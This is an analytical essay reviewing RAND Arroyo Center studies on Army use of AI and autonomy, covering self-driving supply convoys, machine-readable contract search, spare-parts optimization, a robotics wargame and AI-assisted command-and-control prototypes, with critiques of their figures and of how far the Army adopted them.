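In an Arroyo Center study, McKay and eight colleagues (2020) asked how the Army could use self-driving trucks in supply convoys within one to five years, and what that would change for the soldiers who remained.

The idea of automating convoys dates from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs killed and injured many people in them. *Automating Army Convoys*, an article that shares the study's title, describes about 15 years of work without a full commitment from the Army. But in its *RAS Strategy*, a plan for robotic and autonomous systems, the U.S. Army made automated convoys a mid-term priority and expected the technology to carry over to unmanned combat vehicles. The team was therefore advising more on how to automate convoys than on whether to.

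### Three ways to run a convoy

RAND's press release *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) places the study in Arroyo's Forces and Logistics program but does not name the Army office that requested it. It compares three designs with the Army's existing practice.

| Design | Who rides in the trucks | Reduction in soldiers at risk | State of the technology in early 2020 |
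|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crew in the lead truck and one soldier in each follower | 28 percent | Ready for cities and highways |
| Partially unmanned | A crew in the lead truck and nobody in the followers | 37 percent | Several years away, even on highways |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody | 78 percent | Did not exist |

The first two percentages are surprisingly close. A truck normally carries two soldiers, so if removing one from each follower reduces the number at risk by 28 percent, removing both should reduce it by 56 percent. The partially unmanned design probably needs more crewed trucks, since each group of unmanned trucks must have a leader, but the release doesn't explain why the reduction is smaller. The design that the Army could adopt immediately offered about three-quarters of the reduction offered by the partially unmanned design, which would have to wait.

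These figures count soldiers on the road, not deaths or injuries. If automated trucks stopped more often than ordinary ones, the remaining soldiers could spend longer in danger.

### Why the team wanted a driver in every truck

The main tactical risk was that an unmanned truck would meet an obstacle its software couldn't handle and stop, making the trucks around it an easy target. Developers had tested self-driving technology mostly on well-kept roads with standard signs and markings, but an Army convoy may have to cross open country, pass herds of animals or drive through an attack. A soldier in the cab can take the wheel and keep the convoy moving.

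McKay's team therefore recommended the minimally manned design as a bridge to the partially unmanned one. The Army would immediately reduce the number of soldiers at risk, and the drivers' experience would help developers improve the software.

This plan's weakness is that it depends on a driver who usually has nothing to do. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article on trust in AI, warns that attention may wane when people only watch displays, and that people often trust a generally reliable system even when they know it sometimes fails. A driver who hasn't touched the wheel for three hours may be slow to react in an ambush. As the software improves, drivers will have fewer reasons to stay alert, so the bridging design could become less safe in this respect.

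The team recognized part of this problem and said the design's main technical drawback was human factors, meaning the fit between a machine and its user. It also expected some soldiers' mental workload to rise. The crew of a lead truck would have to manage the unmanned trucks behind them as well as their own, although the convoy commander might have fewer people and vehicles to supervise.

### What to settle before buying

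The team told the Army to write clear and practical technical requirements early, when developers could still cheaply reduce risks such as cyberattack. It singled out three issues for design and training: how the truck presents sensor information to the driver, how it gives warnings through more than one sense, and how it communicates with the outside. A usable requirement would need numbers. It might state how many seconds of warning a driver must get before taking over, on which kinds of road, and how often the system may fail to give that warning.

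RAND also warned in its release that the Army, under pressure to protect soldiers, might use the trucks before solving their problems. An honest assessment of the trucks' readiness would give commanders grounds to refuse to use them too early.

Personnel offices also had to prepare, because the team expected the Army to need more senior drivers and fewer beginners. This shift would affect recruiting, training and the makeup of transportation units. It could be difficult to manage because today's beginners are the Army's main source of senior drivers.

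### What the Army did next

The Army went ahead with unmanned followers, the option the team had considered premature. In September 2020 it began a yearlong demonstration with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and put the equipment on all 60 of the company's trucks. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes a two-soldier crew leading four unmanned trucks, which would remove eight of the ten soldiers usually needed for five trucks. RAND's 37 percent figure is probably based on fewer followers for each leader, more escort vehicles or both, so it is a poor guide to what the Army's version would achieve.

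Johnson and colleagues wrote that the Army did not intend to shrink truck companies. Crews would take turns driving, resting and guarding the convoy, so the trucks could run around the clock. Each trip would expose fewer soldiers, but the company would make more trips, so the total risk to its soldiers might fall by much less than the risk on a single convoy.

Johnson and colleagues reported that the trucks could already follow a leader on any surface and in any conditions. However, Johnson commanded the company testing them, and Overton led the Army's work on requirements for the technology. They gave no counts of stops, collisions or takeovers, which are needed to judge whether the team had been too cautious.

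The Army followed Arroyo's advice closely in one respect. According to Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, developers used soldiers' comments to update the software every 90 days. Forterra makes self-driving systems, so it has an interest in the program's success.

As of 2021, the Army planned to equip six truck companies, start adding the technology to other types of truck as early as 2027, and have one crew lead nine follower trucks by the 2030s. It is unconfirmed whether the Army has kept to this schedule. *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*, a supplier's article in OEM Off-Highway, describes more recent Army projects that still put people in the lead truck. The team's judgment that full automation would take much longer has held up so far.

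The people who could act on the study work in different parts of the Army. In 2021 a branch of Army Futures Command was writing the requirements for the trucks and collecting data at Fort Polk to revise the Army's manual on motor transport. That command has since become part of the Army Transformation and Training Command. Changing the number and rank of drivers would require the Army's personnel and force-planning staffs, while a company commander could decide how long a driver should watch the road before a break.

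### Searching the Army's contracts

Arroyo's contracting study dealt with a more basic obstacle to using AI. Much of the Army's information is in a form that computers can't search. Army Contracting Command awarded almost 170,000 contracts worth $56.4 billion in fiscal 2016, and often stored them as PDF files. Its databases held some facts about each contract in fixed fields, but a full description of the goods, services and customer's needs was often only in the document. Officials therefore had no good way to find out what the Army was buying across thousands of contracts.

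William Marcellino and colleagues built tools that made the documents machine-readable, indexed their contents and let an analyst search all of them together. To show that the tools were useful, they ran a trial that identified contracts with more than $1 billion in unliquidated obligations, which is money the Army had committed but not yet paid. They suggested that the Army might be able to use that money elsewhere.

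RAND's brochure lists the result as a projected saving of $1 billion or more, which is generous. The trial found places to look for savings, and the amount recovered could be far smaller. Some of the money may be owed for work that contractors haven't finished or billed for, and some may come from budgets that the Army can no longer spend on anything new. A contracting officer would have to check each case, and the Army's financial managers would then have to decide what they could legally move.

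The brochure also doesn't give the tools' error rates. An auditor would especially want to know their recall, the share of relevant contracts they find. The technique itself has probably aged, since current language models can read and summarize PDFs directly. The other obstacles the team identified, in the command's hardware, software and policies, would also hinder a newer tool.

Army Contracting Command and the assistant secretary for financial management both have seats on the committee that oversees Arroyo, according to RAND's list of members. These are the two offices best placed to use the finding, and their seats give them a regular channel to the researchers, but that doesn't show that either office used the finding.

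### Spare parts, where the Army adopted the result

There is better evidence that Arroyo's work on spare parts, which Kenneth Girardini, Candice Miller and Rick Eden published in 2023, was used. Brigade combat teams, the Army's main ground fighting units, had each decided which parts to keep for repairs. Performance varied widely, and the stocks cost about $130 million a year. An Arroyo team developed a mathematical optimization process to choose the parts instead. The process belongs to the same family of methods as the solver PAF tested for planning air attacks, so whether it counts as AI depends on how broadly one uses the term.

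RAND reports that the new lists performed better, cost $10 million to fund and reduced the yearly cost of holding stock by about $36 million. The Army has since applied the method to larger stocks in Europe and South Korea. RAND projected that a follow-up project on the parts kept in repair shops would save another $10 million to $20 million a year, but it based that estimate on simulations.

The spare-parts method was probably easier to adopt than automated trucks. Logistics staff can review a parts list before anyone relies on it, compare it with past demand and correct it later, while an automated truck may need a tired driver to take over within seconds.

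### A wargame of uncertain origin

In the 2020 tabletop wargame by Tarraf and colleagues, players fought battles between US and Russian forces in two games, a baseline and one with more advanced AI. Keller (2021), in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks*, explains that people controlled the US robotic vehicles remotely in one scenario. In the other, set in the 2030s, US forces had fully autonomous vehicles. The Russian side had conventional armored vehicles in both.

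Remotely operated vehicles did worse than either autonomous or crewed ones, and opponents could easily exploit their weaknesses. Destroying the crewed control vehicle also disabled the robots that depended on it. Players sent the robots ahead as armed scouts and often used them openly as bait.

Two games can't establish how much better autonomous vehicles would be than remote ones. The researchers wrote vulnerability to jamming into the rules, so part of the remote vehicles' disadvantage came from an assumption. Players also changed how they used the robots as they learned. The games' more reliable contribution was to bring soldiers and engineers together to discuss which limitations a commander would refuse to accept.

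Later field experience supports some of these observations. In September 2023 the Army began forming an experimental platoon of 18 infantry soldiers with drones and ground robots. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) reports that the ground robots drew fire away from soldiers but had trouble with range and power, and that units had to manage radio frequencies to keep their own systems from jamming one another. It also reports that soldiers often opened fire too early, before the robots had made first contact with the enemy as planned.

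RAND's summary of the wargame doesn't name the center or the client, and other sources don't settle either question. The wargame's subject doesn't identify the center, because NDRI has also studied ground forces. *Assessing the Value of Information Superiority for Ground Forces*, by Gonzales, Moore and colleagues, was an NDRI study for a joint office concerned with command and intelligence systems. *Lightning over water*, by Matsumura and colleagues, covered the Army's light forces and came from a project that NDRI and Arroyo shared and that the Army and the Secretary's office both paid for. The wargame could fit either pattern or be Arroyo's alone, so for now it can safely be attributed only to RAND.

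The same caution applies to RAND's *One Team, One Fight*, a 2025 study of the difficulties the Army may face in pairing soldiers with AI. Its subtitle includes "U.S. Army", but its catalog description doesn't mention Arroyo.

Young and Winstead identify the commander of the Maneuver Center of Excellence, the Army's school and development center for infantry and armor, as the officer responsible for robotics requirements. Based on the wargame, that officer could require a robot to keep working, or withdraw safely, after losing its control vehicle. The decision is becoming more pressing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army planned to field its first platoons combining soldiers and robots by 2027.

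### The Army's new command systems

The Army's main current test of AI in command is Next Generation Command and Control, a set of prototypes built largely from commercial technology. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes exercises in which the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to review sensor data and propose targets, and a commander then decided whether to fire. The 25th Infantry Division is also testing prototypes.

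Army officials expect these tools to reduce the mental burden on soldiers. In the convoy study, however, automation removed some tasks but added others, and could leave the remaining soldiers with more to do. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI in command systems redistributes mental work between people and machines rather than just speeding up the old process. The exercises could test the officials' expectation by measuring how much staff officers have to check, how many errors they catch and how well they work when the system fails.

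McKay's convoy team wanted the Army to specify requirements early, while the officials in charge of the prototypes are using the exercises to find out what each level of command needs. Trying software with soldiers first makes sense when nobody knows which uses will help, and McKay's team also wanted continual feedback from users. But a unit can grow attached to a prototype before anyone has decided which failures are unacceptable. For targeting in particular, the Army would do well to set those limits before it expands the trials.

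The data problem has changed since Arroyo studied contracts. Contract files sit in offices with power and network connections, but a company in the field may have little of either. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, told Heininger that storage and computing put almost no limits on AI at the strategic level, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." More central computing will only partly help. In June, Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that the Army had received 200 proposals after asking industry for ideas. In November, Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many units still weren't built to use more data.

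Arroyo's advice about making records readable is still useful for depots, contracting offices and headquarters. For a unit in combat, the Army also needs to know which data the software can do without when the network fails. The Command and Control Future Capability Directorate is working out what each level of command needs, so it would be a natural client for a study of this.

### Unpublished studies

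Some of Arroyo's work may already address it. RAND's brochure says the public has no access to the materials behind some of the projects it lists. A classified study of targeting software, or an evaluation that persuaded the Army to abandon a product, could have mattered more than any work discussed here without appearing in the public record.

Readers therefore can't conclude from the published reports that Arroyo concentrates on trucks and supplies and neglects intelligence or AI talent. They can judge the reasoning in a particular study, but not how often Arroyo's advice on AI has been right, how often the Army has followed it, or whether later work for the Army reversed it. An Army official with access could ask Arroyo for the unpublished studies on a subject before commissioning another one.
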